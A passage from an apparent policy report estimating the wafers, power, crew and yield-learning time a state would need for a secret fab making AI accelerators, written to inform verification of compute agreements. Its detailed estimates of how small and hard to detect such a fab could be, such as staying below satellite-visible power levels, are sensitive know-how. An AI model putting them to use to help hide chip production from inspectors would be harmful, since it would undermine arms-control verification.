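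If the state also made the memory in secret, it would need a different manufacturing process with its own specialists. Suppose each stack contains eight memory dies of 110 mm², and half of all dies survive processing and stacking. Then 1.25 million stacks require about 1,400 wafers a month, more than three times as many as the processors.

A secret programme might be able to use ordinary memory instead of high-bandwidth memory, but it would get less training from each chip. Huawei's 950PR has the same processor as the 950DT but, in Epoch AI's view, probably uses memory similar to that in phones. The 950PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT's. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed, and Patel and colleagues consider slower memory unsuitable for training leading language models with current methods.

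The package also contains interposers, slabs of silicon whose wiring connects the processor to its memory. Each 910C has two, according to TrendForce. If each interposer has twice the area of the die it carries, the programme needs another 370 wafers a month. Interposers need only coarse wiring, so an ordinary older fab could make them.

### What an older process would cost

A state could avoid the hardest part of the work by choosing an older process. A 28 nm process prints most layers in a single exposure, and far more engineers have worked on one than on newer processes. Names such as "28 nm" and "7 nm" no longer describe any physical dimension on the chip. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, suggest reading them as generations, like 4G and 5G.

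No well-known 28 nm chip was built for training large models, so the performance of one has to be estimated. Nvidia's largest 28 nm processor, from 2015, has 8 billion transistors on 601 mm². Its 7 nm A100, from 2020, has 54 billion on 826 mm², about five times as many per square millimetre. Suppose a 28 nm version of the 910C, with dies of the same size, does a fifth of the work of the original. This assumes the same clock speed, which favours the older process. If the process is mature, with 0.1 defects per cm², 51% of dies work. Each wafer then provides 2.6 H100-equivalents, and the running example takes about 1,600 wafers a month, four times as many as at 7 nm. If the chips did only a tenth of the work, it would take 3,200.

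Making the silicon at an older node would not cost much more. *CATCH* (2025), a cost-analysis tool, lists processing costs of $0.13 per mm² at 7 nm and $0.034 at 40 nm. At the 7 nm rate, all 9,800 wafers in the running example would cost about $90 million. Processing four times as many wafers at somewhat above the 40 nm rate would cost a little over $100 million. Both sums are small compared with the cost of building the fab. Packaging is a bigger problem, because the state would have to assemble 625,000 chips instead of 125,000.

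Electricity is a bigger problem for the state than wafers. Running 100,000 H100s takes about 100 megawatts. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, uses about 1.8 times as much electricity per operation as the H100, so 7 nm chips with the same total capacity would draw about 180 megawatts. If a 28 nm chip used three to five times as much energy per operation as a 7 nm one, the total would be 540 to 900 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Satellites can usually identify a data centre of 10 megawatts. At that size, the state would need 54 to 90 sites for the 28 nm chips, compared with 18 for the 7 nm chips. The data centres would therefore be much harder to hide with the older process, although the fab would be easier to staff.

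Koopmanschap and Barten claim that covert fabs become feasible as an agreement's compute threshold falls, because the required complexity and size both drop. This is right for targets of around 1,000 H100-equivalents, but at 100,000 a state has to master a process as complex as SMIC's. At 7 nm, a lower target reduces the fab's size but not its complexity, since a fab making 40 wafers a month needs the same recipe as one making 4,000. If the target is small enough, however, the state can use an older process. At 28 nm, a stock of 1,000 H100-equivalents would take about 16 wafers a month and draw 5 to 9 megawatts, which a single site below the 10-megawatt line could supply.

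### Small beside any commercial fab

An output of 410 wafers a month is tiny by commercial standards. Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The secret fab's output would be less than 1% of the 2026 capacity. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped about 976,000 wafers from its 3 nm and 5 nm lines in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, TSMC would ship the programme's two-year requirement in less than a day. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that SMIC had already run tens of thousands of wafers of the main Ascend die by October 2024.

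A state could get the same chips by diverting 1% of SMIC's advanced wafers, without building a new fab or hiring a new crew. A clandestine fab therefore makes sense only if inspectors watch declared fabs closely enough to catch a diversion of that size, which the rest of the calculation assumes.

Wafers usually travel through a fab in carriers of 25. At 410 wafers a month, the secret fab would start a new carrier about every two days. If each wafer spent two and a half months in production, the building would hold about a thousand wafers in forty or so carriers at any time. The fab would receive a few boxes of blank wafers a week, too few for a supplier or customs office to find unusual.

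The machines would stand idle for much of the time. A modern deep-ultraviolet lithography machine can expose more than 200 wafers an hour. If each 7 nm-class wafer needs about 80 exposures, 410 wafers a month would occupy one machine for roughly 160 of the month's 730 hours. The fab would still need one machine to make 40 wafers a month. At the 2,000 wafers a month needed for 500,000 H100-equivalents, it would need a second, and probably a third to cover breakdowns.

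Between about 40 and 1,000 wafers a month, the size of the crew depends mostly on how many kinds of machine the process uses and how many hours a day the fab runs. Halving the output would leave some machines idle for longer, but the fab would still need every kind of machine and the specialists who look after each kind.

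## The crew that keeps a small fab running

A fab for the running example would start about 410 wafers a month, and a capacity of 500 allows for some bad months. There is no published estimate of the operating crew, so an analyst has to count the kinds of machine, estimate how much attention they need, convert that attention into people, and add the engineers and plant staff whose numbers hardly depend on output. Repeating the estimate for 5,000 wafer starts a month shows how much of the crew is fixed. Both estimates assume a process that already works, so they exclude the extra engineers needed in the start-up years.

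### One of every machine

The best public inventory of a modern fab's machines is in *A New High-Volume/Low-Mix Simulation Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hassoun, Kopp and colleagues, 2019), which describes a simulated fab for testing scheduling methods. Co-author Adar Kalir plans factory operations at Intel. The simulated fab starts 5,100 wafers a week, or about 22,000 a month, of two products with 632 and 374 process steps. It has 1,054 tools in 105 groups of interchangeable tools. Many etching and deposition machines contain several chambers that work independently, and the model counts each of these chambers as a tool, so the fab has fewer than 1,054 separate machines.

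A complete line needs at least 105 tools, one from each group. Commercial fabs install at least two from each group so that one breakdown cannot stop the line. In the model, a single tool could have done the work of each of the ten least-used groups. A secret fab could leave out most of these spares if it accepted that the line would sometimes stop.

A 7 nm-class process without EUV has more steps than either product in the model. Hassoun and Kalir (2017), in *Towards a New Simulation Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, write that processes of around a thousand steps, twice the model's average, are no longer uncommon. Even with twice the work per wafer, one tool of each kind is enough on average at 500 wafer starts a month. Dry etching, which removes material with reactive gas, has the least spare capacity, and each of its chambers would be busy about 60% of the time. Furnaces hold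 100 to 150 wafers at a time, but a fab this small starts only one carrier of 25 wafers every day and a half, so it would have to release carriers in groups of about four or run its furnaces mostly empty.

At 5,000 wafer starts a month, most groups need more than one tool. Scaling the model's counts by output, doubling them for the longer process and keeping at least two tools in each group gives about 400 tools. Lithography needs a separate estimate because the model's 207 lithography tools would each expose only five or six wafers an hour, while a modern machine can expose more than 200. At that speed, two of each of the 11 kinds of lithography tool are more than enough.

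The model also gives the share of time that tools are out of service, from 3.5% for measuring instruments to about 20% for implanters and polishing machines. The table shows how many technicians would be at work at any moment if each tool that is down occupied one technician on average. Sometimes two people will be working on a tool, and sometimes it will be waiting for a part or a test result. Each of these technician positions is listed as a post.

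| Area | Kinds of tool (one of each at 500 wafer starts) | Maintenance posts at 500 | Tools at 5,000 wafer starts | Maintenance posts at 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | 21 | 2.4 | 166 | 19.1 |
| Wet etching and cleaning | 14 | 1.5 | 51 | 5.6 |
| Lithography | 11 | 1.5 | 22 | 3.0 |
| Thin films | 11 | 1.6 | 40 | 5.9 |
| Insulating films | 10 | 2.0 | 28 | 5.5 |
| Furnaces | 10 | 0.8 | 33 | 2.5 |
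| Implantation | 9 | 1.8 | 18 | 3.7 |
| Polishing | 6 | 1.2 | 15 | 3.0 |
| Measurement and inspection | 13 | 0.5 | 43 | 1.5 |
| Total | 105 | 13.3 | 416 | 49.8 |

Of the 13 tools that are down at any moment in the small fab, only three or four have broken. The others are undergoing planned maintenance, which the fab can schedule for the daytime. In the model, every tool breaks down once a week on average, so a line of 105 would have about 15 breakdowns a day, with repairs averaging a little over five hours. These are round figures chosen for a simulation, and they may be too high for a fab whose machines are often idle. Light use also means less frequent planned maintenance for etchers, implanters and polishing machines, which are serviced after a set number of wafers, but not for furnaces, lithography machines and measuring instruments, which are serviced by the calendar. But a state that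 had bought its machines second-hand and could not call the manufacturer would probably have more breakdowns and longer repairs.

### Turning posts into people

A week has 168 hours and a full-time worker is paid for about 40, so staffing one post around the clock takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people. Assuming each person misses 42 of the year's 260 working days for holidays, illness and training, they are on duty for 84% of their paid time, and the post needs 4.2 ÷ 0.84 = 5 people. If they missed 25 days, it would need about 4.6.

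Rounding 13.3 maintenance posts up to 14 gives 70 technicians for the small fab. The 50 posts in the larger one need 250.

Operators move the carriers and load the machines. At 500 wafer starts a month, 20 carriers enter production, and each needs loading about a thousand times before its wafers are finished. This means 27 loadings an hour across the fab. If each takes an operator ten minutes, including the walk, between four and five operators are busy on average. Loadings bunch together, especially when carriers travel in groups, so a reasonable central estimate is ten posts, which take 50 people to staff.

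Hassoun and Kalir describe a 1995 fab model that provides a check from the time when people still carried the wafers. The modelled fab has 211 tools and 83 operators and starts 84 carriers a week on routes of just over 200 steps, so each operator handles about 200 loadings a week. At that rate, the secret fab would need 23 posts, or 115 people, which is a fair upper estimate. The model divides its operators into 28 types. A fab that copied this division would need at least 28 posts however few wafers it made, so a small crew depends on operators who can work anywhere in the building.

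### The crew by role

The engineers mostly work days, and their number depends on how many specialities the fab must cover, because a process engineer who has spent ten years on etching cannot take over the polishing recipes. The production steps fall into eight areas, which are the rows of the table above except measurement and inspection. With two process engineers in each area, so that one can cover when the other is ill or asleep, the fab needs 16. In the central estimate of 30, each process engineer looks after three or four kinds of tool, and in the high estimate of 52, each looks after two. The fab needs somewhat fewer equipment engineers, because technicians do much of the hands-on work.

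Integration engineers make the separate steps work together. If an etch starts cutting slightly deeper trenches, for example, they decide whether the later filling and polishing steps have to change. In the next table, yield engineers include the people who run electrical tests and examine failed dies under electron microscopes.

The building needs its own crew. Some of the gases used in a fab are poisonous and others ignite in air, so somebody has to watch the gas supply even when production stops. Other workers run the water purification plant, treat the acid waste, and keep the power and the cleanroom air within limits. In the central estimate, this work takes four posts staffed around the clock and ten people on days. Automation staff maintain the software that tracks every wafer carrier and sends the right recipe to each machine.

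The next table combines these estimates. The machine counts and downtime come from Hassoun and colleagues, and the other ratios are planning assumptions. The low estimate assumes that light use cuts maintenance by 40%, and the high estimate assumes a spare tool in every group and the 1995 loading rate. The estimates for 5,000 wafer starts assume that an overhead track carries the wafers. Without a track, about 270 loadings an hour would require about 90 posts, or 450 people.

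| Role | 500: low | 500: central | 500: high | 5,000: low | 5,000: central | 5,000: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 25 | 50 | 115 | 40 | 75 | 150 |
| Maintenance technicians | 40 | 70 | 135 | 150 | 250 | 375 |
| Shift leaders | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Process engineers | 16 | 30 | 52 | 35 | 60 | 105 |
| Equipment engineers | 12 | 25 | 40 | 30 | 55 | 90 |
| Integration engineers | 4 | 8 | 15 | 7 | 12 | 25 |
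| Yield engineers and test staff | 5 | 12 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Facilities, gas and water | 15 | 30 | 55 | 30 | 60 | 110 |
| Automation | 4 | 10 | 20 | 12 | 25 | 45 |
| Planning, stores, safety, management | 6 | 15 | 33 | 16 | 33 | 60 |
| Total | 132 | 260 | 500 | 340 | 610 | 1,030 |

On the central estimates, cutting output by 90%, from 5,000 wafer starts a month to 500, cuts the crew by only 57%. The number of engineers in the four engineering rows halves, from 147 to 75. Most of the reduction is in technicians, because the larger fab has four times as many tools to maintain. Below 500 wafer starts, there are few jobs left to cut. At 40, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents in two years, the fab would need fewer operators and somewhat less maintenance, but it would keep all its specialists, and the crew would still be around 200. At 1,000, the cautious estimate for the running example,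 the fab would need a second chamber in most of the etching groups and a few more operators, bringing the crew to about 300.

These totals combine many small guesses, and the errors in them may not be independent. A state with poor machines, for example, would need more technicians, engineers and spares at once. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the true total would probably lie well inside the range from 132 to 500.

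### The share of engineers

Workforce accounting is a search for missing engineers, so the mix of roles matters as much as the total. In *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, Karsten and Koslosky (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) report that scientists and engineers make up 39% of the American chip fabrication workforce. The technicians who install, maintain and repair the machines hold nearly half of foundry jobs, and in 2022 about 82% of those jobs required no more than a high school diploma.

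In the central estimate for the small fab, the four engineering rows add up to 75 of the 260 people, or 29%. This is lower than the American figure of 39%, even though a small fab's share should be higher because a fab needs some specialities whatever its size. At 39%, the crew would include about 100 engineers. In *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High-Skilled Foreign Talent*, Hunt (2022) suggests that skilled engineering jobs may make up half the staff of a leading-edge fab, and notes that almost half of TSMC's employees had at least a master's degree in 2018.

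Part of the gap is probably real. Engineers at a commercial fab spend much of their time raising output, cutting costs and introducing new products, and a secret fab making one chip could skip most of that work. But the table may also include too few engineers to watch the process at night, because it assumes technicians can manage then. A safer estimate is 75 to 100 experienced engineers. Most of the remaining 160 or so staff could come from other industries with modest retraining. Pharmaceutical workers, for instance, are used to cleanrooms, and chemical plant workers are used to handling dangerous gases.

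The state could not replace engineers as easily. According to Karsten and Koslosky, firms reported in a 2023 US government survey that engineers without industry experience typically need one to two years of additional specialised training. A beginner hired when the fab opened might spend most of the two-year production period learning the job.

### Why a large fab's ratios mislead

Hunt estimates how many workers American subsidies would require by assuming about 3,000 per logic fab (one that makes processors), even for older processes, and about 6,000 per memory fab. The rule suits that purpose, but it can't be scaled down to a fab of 500 wafer starts a month. If 3,000 people run a fab of 35,000 wafer starts a month, a typical size for a large one, a proportional crew for 500 would be 43 people. They could fill eight or nine posts around the clock, with nobody left over to be an engineer.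 Treating 3,000 as the smallest crew that can run any fab is the opposite error, and it makes a secret fab look far more conspicuous than it would be.

The same commercial figure does provide a check on the maintenance estimate. At 35,000 wafer starts a month, the rule of one technician per tool out of service gives about 1,600 technicians, compared with 1,500 for half of Hunt's 3,000 workers. The inputs are too rough to expect such close agreement, but the comparison makes an error of a factor of two or three unlikely at large scale. The rule gives far fewer technicians at 500 wafer starts because there are far fewer machines.

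CSIS's *Reshoring Semiconductor Manufacturing* gives a lower figure for large fabs, estimating that each needs hundreds of skilled workers and in some cases over a thousand. The two figures are compatible if "skilled" excludes many operators and technicians. CSIS uses its figure to show how hard it will be for commercial fabs to recruit, and does not relate it to output.

### What Rapidus needed

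The most useful real comparison is Rapidus, a Japanese company trying to start mass production of 2 nm chips at a new plant in Chitose, Hokkaido. Its pilot line began operating in April 2025. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, reported that around 150 Rapidus engineers were then running more than 200 machines.

If those 150 people covered every hour of the week, about 30 would be on duty at a time. The central estimate of 260 people for the secret fab also has 30 posts filled around the clock, plus 110 people who work days. The pilot line had at least twice as many machines as the secret fab's minimum of 105 tools, and a 2 nm process is more demanding than a 7 nm one, so 150 people looks low by comparison. But the line was only just producing its first trial wafers, had no output target like a secret fab's, and may not have run at night. Rapidus also employed people elsewhere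 who supported the line without operating it.

Rapidus had more than 1,000 regular employees by December 2025, well over a year before it planned to start mass production, according to the Japanese economy ministry's progress report, *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (METI, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the business plan calls for roughly 6,000 wafer starts a month at first, rising to about 25,000 within a year. The table gives a range of 340 to 1,030 people for 5,000 wafer starts, so 1,000 employees for 6,000 is near the top of the range. A company total also includes sales staff, support for customers' chip designers and packaging researchers. But DIGITIMES reported that Rapidus planned to have between 1,000 and 2,000 employees by 2027, and if most of 2,000 people worked in the fab, the table's estimate for the larger fab size would be too low by a factor of two or more.

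In early 2024, 20 to 30 people were joining Rapidus every month, the company's senior human resources manager told the Government of Japan (2024). At that rate, recruiting 260 people would take 9 to 13 months, even for a project with public money, national publicity and freedom to advertise. A secret employer could not recruit openly, though a state can transfer staff by order.

Rapidus is a single case, and a company that is still starting up is a poor match for a working fab. Natural comparisons would be SkyWater, a small American contract manufacturer, and research lines such as those at imec in Belgium, Albany NanoTech in New York State and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. We found no headcount for any of their lines that could be matched to a wafer capacity. Total staff numbers can't be used instead, because a research institute also employs people who design devices or write software and never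 enter a cleanroom.

### How far automation reduces the crew

Automation has already removed most of the need for operators. The 1995 model had 83 of them because people loaded and unloaded the machines. The 2019 model by Hassoun and colleagues leaves operators out, and Hassoun and Kalir explain that fully automated fabs have reduced the need to represent them. An overhead transport system in the secret fab could cut operator posts from ten to perhaps three, which would save 35 people at normal hours. The fab would need around five more automation staff, so the net saving would be 30 people out of 260.

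Automating wafer transport would help little, because operators are only a fifth of the crew and are the easiest workers to find. It would also make the fab somewhat harder to hide, since a transport system for a whole fab is a large and specialised purchase. At 27 loadings an hour, carrying the wafers by hand is practical.

It is less clear that automation reduces the number of engineers and technicians. CSET expected in 2020 that demand for highly skilled chip workers would remain high despite automation, and more recent evidence is consistent with that. Karsten and Koslosky analysed 3,441 American job advertisements for chip manufacturing from January 2023 to April 2025. Engineers were the largest group, followed by technicians and then software developers. Automation evidently replaces some factory-floor work with software jobs. The advertisements came from companies that were expanding,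 so they indicate which kinds of worker the industry lacked, but not how many a fully automated fab would need.

Rapidus has made the boldest recent claims about automation. According to Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, an analyst's account based on a company briefing, the plant moves wafers on a ceiling-mounted grid instead of the usual linear track and processes them one at a time in every step before packaging. Single-wafer processing would suit a secret fab, which would have trouble filling batch furnaces. The account also mentions an "agentic" platform, developed with the software company Cadence, in which AI systems carry out tasks by themselves, but it is for designing chips and would not replace anyone who runs the line.

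Most of this has not yet been proven in production. The project's tasks for the 2026 financial year include installing the new transport and production-control systems on the pilot line and verifying them (METI 2026). We found no measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how many workers such systems save. Until there is one, it is sensible to assume that automation can replace most operators but leaves the number of engineers about the same.

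### Longer hours and idle machines

A state could shrink the crew more by lengthening the working week than by using robots. Changing the shift length alone makes little difference. Four crews on 12-hour shifts work an average of 42 hours a week, which reduces the number of people per post from 5.0 to 4.8. A 60-hour week reduces it to 3.3, so in the central estimate the 30 posts filled around the clock would need 100 people instead of 150. Tired technicians make mistakes on machines that hold months of work, so ruined wafers would offset part of the saving.

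The fab could also close at night and still finish wafers within the two to three months that an advanced fab normally takes. In the model of Hassoun and colleagues, the longer of the two products takes 28.7 days to pass through an empty fab. In a full fab, the median wafer takes 2.6 times as long as its processing alone requires, mostly because it waits for machines. A secret fab would have short queues, so a thousand-step process with the same time per step would take about 45 days, or 68 days if production ran 16 hours a day.

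If the fab closed at night, the crew would have to plan each evening so that no wafer was left between two steps that must follow each other within a limited time, because a freshly cleaned surface begins to oxidise or collect contamination while it waits. At 500 wafer starts, dry etching needs about 60% of all hours. A 16-hour day provides 67%, which leaves almost no margin, so the fab would need second chambers for its busiest etches. Gas and facilities posts would still be staffed overnight. Closing would do little to reduce the technicians' work, which is mostly repairs and maintenance that have to be done at some hour.

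The next table adds these measures one after another. The lean crew starts from the low estimate, with two process engineers per area and reduced maintenance.

| Working pattern | Central crew | Lean crew |
|---|---|---|
| 40-hour weeks, production around the clock | 260 | 130 |
| 60-hour weeks for shift staff | 210 | 105 |
| Production also closed for eight hours a night | 195 | 100 |
| Carriers also moved automatically | 185 | 95 |

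A state could therefore plausibly run the fab with about 200 people, and on paper with about 100. The crew of 100 would include only 37 engineers, with a single equipment engineer in some areas. If that person fell ill, was arrested or went back to a declared employer, a whole class of machines could stop for weeks. The programme might survive one or two such stoppages, since it has two years to meet its target and can tolerate a high rate of waste, but it could not survive them routinely because each one holds up every wafer behind it. A planner with a deadline would probably choose a crew nearer 200, while a cautious verifier should allow for one as small as 100.

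Longer hours would shrink the engineering staff less than the shift crew. Thirty process engineers working 60 hours a week could do the work of 45 working 40, but the fab would still need at least one engineer who understands each process area, such as implantation or polishing. It could get below this limit only by finding engineers with experience in two areas, who are scarcer than specialists, or by borrowing specialists from a declared fab for a few days a month. Borrowing would leave fewer people missing from their usual jobs for a verifier to detect, but more people would know that the secret fab exists.

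### How estimates of this kind go wrong

Published headcounts often leave out essential workers. A commercial fab's payroll excludes most of the contractors who run its gas supply or clean its cleanroom, and many of the service engineers whom the machine makers station there. For example, ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials had all decided by early 2024 to open bases around the Rapidus plant, according to the Government of Japan. If a commercial fab needed 70 maintenance technicians and outsiders did a third of the work, its payroll would include only 47. A secret fab that could not admit the makers' engineers would have to employ all 70 itself.

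Analysts also confuse posts with people. "Thirty people run the fab" may mean 30 on duty, which is 150 on the payroll, or 30 in total. Tool counts cause similar confusion, because a fab can have several times as many chambers as tools. Multiplying one source's staff per tool by another's tools per fab gives a meaningless answer unless both count tools the same way.

Companies also define "engineer" differently. Rapidus's 150 engineers were operating machines, which might be a technician's job at another company. Hunt warns that his occupation tables, which are based on national statistics, probably understate the share of skilled engineers in a fab, because they also cover makers of other electronic components, who need fewer skilled people. The tables put engineers, excluding software developers, at just under a third of the workforce, while Hunt thinks half is possible for a leading-edge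 fab. In the secret fab's central crew of 260, a third would be about 87 engineers and half would be 130. That difference could determine whether anyone notices that the engineers are missing.

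## The engineers needed to reach a usable yield

An operating crew of about 260 people, 75 to 100 of them engineers, can run a process that already works. Getting it to work takes a different mix of people, and usually more of them. Engineers on an established line compare this week's measurements with last month's and correct whatever has drifted, but a new line has no earlier results. Its machine settings are untested on this product, several faults overlap on the same wafer, and correcting one step often upsets a later one that was already tuned. The development crew therefore needs more process, integration and yield engineers than the operating crew, and for a while it needs them at night too.

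### How a fab learns

Engineers improve a process by repeatedly running wafers, measuring them, finding the cause of the failures and changing a recipe. Some faults only show up in a finished transistor or wire, so the wafers have to go through the whole line. In a lightly used fab, that takes about 45 days for a thousand-step process. Diagnosing the failures then takes an expert days to weeks by traditional methods, according to *SemiFA* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that write failure reports. If diagnosis takes two weeks, each cycle lasts about two months. A team that waited for each result would complete 12 cycles in two years, or nine if the fab closed at night.

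Engineers start new wafers while earlier ones are still in the line, and they test many changes on short loops, in which a wafer goes through only the few dozen steps under study and then to an electron microscope. A short loop gives results within days. But it can't show whether a deeper trench will cause trouble in a polishing step three weeks later, so the full cycle time still limits how fast engineers can fix faults that involve several parts of the process.

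Engineers at a small fab also learn less from each cycle. Suppose 20% of dies work and a proposed change should raise this to 24%. With 80 dies on a wafer, engineers need about 21 wafers made the old way and 21 made the new way to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Those 42 wafers are about a tenth of a month's output at 410 wafer starts. The secret fab could therefore test about ten such changes a month if it used every wafer for experiments, while SMIC, with an estimated 60,000 advanced wafers a month, could test more than a thousand. Real trials need more than 21 wafers of each kind because wafers also differ from one another.

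Low volume matters less at the beginning, because the worst early faults ruin most of the dies they touch, and one wafer under a microscope may be enough to reveal them. It matters more later, when the remaining faults are small or rare. A fault that affects one wafer in a thousand would appear about once every ten weeks in the secret fab and 60 times a month at SMIC. A secret fab that can accept a 40% yield may be able to ignore such faults.

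### What slow learning costs

A simple curve describes the fall in defect density:

D(t) = D_end + (D_start − D_end) × 0.5^(t ÷ h)

D(t) is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre after t months. D_end is the level the fab eventually reaches, and h, the halving time, is the number of months engineers take to remove half of the defects still above that level. In the running example, D_end is 0.138, the density at which the Poisson formula gives a 40% yield for the Ascend 910C's 665 mm² dies.

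The halving time is hard to estimate. The best public evidence is the reported rise in the 910C's yield from 20% to 40% within a year. If SMIC's process was approaching 0.1 defects per cm², the usual level for a mature process, that rise implies a halving time of about six months. SMIC was running far more wafers than the secret fab would, so six months may be too short for a small line, unless it starts with SMIC's solutions.

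The target of 100,000 H100-equivalents in two years assumed a steady 40% yield from the first day. The next table instead counts from the first wafer and shows how many chips the fab would make while its yield improves, still at 410 wafer starts a month.

| Defects per cm² at the start | Halving time | H100-equivalents in two years | Wafer starts per month needed for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 months | 85,000 | 480 |
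| 0.3 | 6 months | 72,000 | 570 |
| 0.3 | 12 months | 57,000 | 720 |
| 1.0 | 3 months | 58,000 | 700 |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 28,000 | 1,460 |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 8,000 | 5,200 |

At 0.3 defects per cm², about 14% of dies work on the first day. At 1.0, fewer than one in 700 do, so most wafers contain no working die. A fab that starts at 1.0 with a six-month halving time takes 18 months to reach a 20% yield. In its first two years, it loses as much output as if it had stood idle for 17 months.

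A state can compensate for low yield by starting more wafers, but the operating crew, which barely grows at 700 wafer starts a month, more than doubles at 5,200. Smaller dies also help. With 400 mm² dies, the fab in the fifth row would lose 58% of its output instead of 72%. A state willing to wait could also add the learning period before the two years begin, but it would have to keep the development crew together, in secret, for longer.

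The starting density and the halving time both depend on whether the crew has run the process before.

### Moving a process with the people who know it

When TSMC moved an advanced process into its first Arizona fab, the yield apparently matched that of comparable fabs in Taiwan about six months after trial production began. Trial production of 4 nm-class chips started in April 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona achieves production yields similar to those at its fabs*, after a shortage of skilled workers had delayed the project. That October, Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC's American division, said in a webinar that the share of working chips was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable Taiwanese fabs, a participant told Fortune (2024). Mass production began in the same quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor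 challenges* (2026).

*TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) gives two reasons to discount the comparison. First, fabs in Taiwan had already been making 4 nm chips in volume for more than two years, so the recipes were mature before TSMC transferred them to Arizona. Second, most of the early Arizona dies measured around 100 mm², while a fab in Tainan was making Nvidia processors of nearly 800 mm², and defects lower the yield of small dies less than that of large ones. If Arizona had 0.15 defects per cm² and Taiwan 0.10, their yields would differ by only 4 points for a 100 mm² die but by almost 15 for a 665 mm² die.

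Later statements support Cassidy's, though they also come from the company. In July 2026, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that Arizona's yield was no worse than the flagship Taiwan fab's, according to Mail.ru's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США*, which relays a Reuters report. In January, he had said that moving TSMC's newest technology abroad for mass production would take at least a year even if the company hurried, according to The Business Times' *TSMC eyes smaller tech gap between US and Taiwan chipmaking fabs*.

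TSMC moved people along with the recipes. It sent American recruits to Taiwan for training and brought experienced Taiwanese staff to Arizona. There seems to be no reliable public count of either group, though those two numbers would be the best guide to the crew a secret transfer needs. TSMC has more than 83,000 employees, yet Patel, Lee and Koch thought that a proposed fab in the United Arab Emirates might have disrupted the Arizona project because only so many Taiwanese engineers can start up a foreign fab. In May 2026 TSMC was still having trouble getting visas for overseas hires, according to Focus Taiwan.

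A secret fab would have a harder time than TSMC's Arizona fab. Its machines might differ from those in the declared fab, the toolmakers' engineers could not visit, and asking the parent fab a question would reveal the project to one more person. But a 7 nm-class process is older and better understood than the one TSMC moved to Arizona. For a state that already runs such a process, it seems reasonable to assume that defect density starts at around 0.3 per cm² and halves every three to six months. The running example would then lose between 15% and 28% of its output.

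### Developing a process from scratch

The main public figure for the size of a development crew comes from Liang Mong-song's resignation letter to SMIC's board. Liang, who had led process development at TSMC and then worked for Samsung, became SMIC's co-chief executive in November 2017. Three years later he wrote that he had completed five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in a little over three years, and that the average company would need more than ten years. He credited "more than 2,000 engineers" who worked under him. Zafar's article *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* includes a translation of the whole letter.

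The letter is imperfect evidence. Chinese online media circulated it, and SMIC was still trying to establish Liang's intentions when Fortune (2020) reported on it. He later withdrew his resignation, according to the South China Morning Post. He was also asking the board for a fair evaluation of his record, which gave him a motive to overstate the achievement. He had less reason to exaggerate the headcount, since the same result with fewer people would have been more impressive.

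"Completed" also has a narrow meaning here, since the letter's three years do not include the later work of raising the yield. Liang expected small-scale trial production of 7 nm chips in April 2021, but Grunewald and Phenicie date volume production of SMIC's 7 nm-class process to 2023, five years after TSMC's. The engineers presumably spent much of the time in between on yield.

Two thousand engineers working for 3.1 years is about 6,200 engineer-years for all five generations. Nobody has published how that effort was divided, but the 7 nm generation was probably the hardest. If it took between a quarter and a half of the total, that is 1,550 to 3,100 engineer-years, or roughly 500 to 1,000 engineers over three years. Including the work after 2020 would raise the estimate for a usable yield, while excluding SMIC's work for commercial customers and its early research on 5 nm and 3 nm would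 lower it.

SMIC also started with experienced engineers. Zafar writes, without giving a source, that Liang brought 200 engineers with him from Samsung. If he did, about one engineer in ten had already worked at a company whose most advanced processes were well ahead of SMIC's. A country with no advanced chip industry would have neither these engineers nor the other 1,800, who at least had experience with a 28 nm line.

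### What algorithms can do in place of engineers

The obstacle is a shortage of experienced engineers, so a state would want to know how much of their work software can do. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test at Lam Research, a maker of etching machines, and reported it in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*. They turned the development of one etch into a game in which players chose the pressure, gas flows, plasma power and wafer temperature needed to cut a deep, narrow hole of a specified shape in silicon dioxide. A simulator, which Lam had calibrated on existing data, returned measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost $1,000 and each batch of recipes another $1,000, close to the real price of an experiment. The player who reached the target at the lowest cost won.

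Six process engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. The best reached the target for $105,000. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress. The researchers also ran three versions of Bayesian optimisation 100 times each. This method uses a statistical model of earlier experiments to choose the next one. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. One run that the researchers let continue past that engineer's budget reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

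When the expert did the rough tuning and then handed over to the best algorithm, the median cost fell to $52,000. If she handed over too early, the algorithm searched with little direction and the total usually rose above $105,000. If she handed over too late, she had already spent the money on slow fine-tuning. Kanarik and colleagues concluded that human expertise would remain essential for the foreseeable future. They also suggested that the algorithm's strength in fine-tuning might matter most where a process only needs retuning, for instance after a move to another machine. Most of the work in a secret transfer is retuning of this kind.

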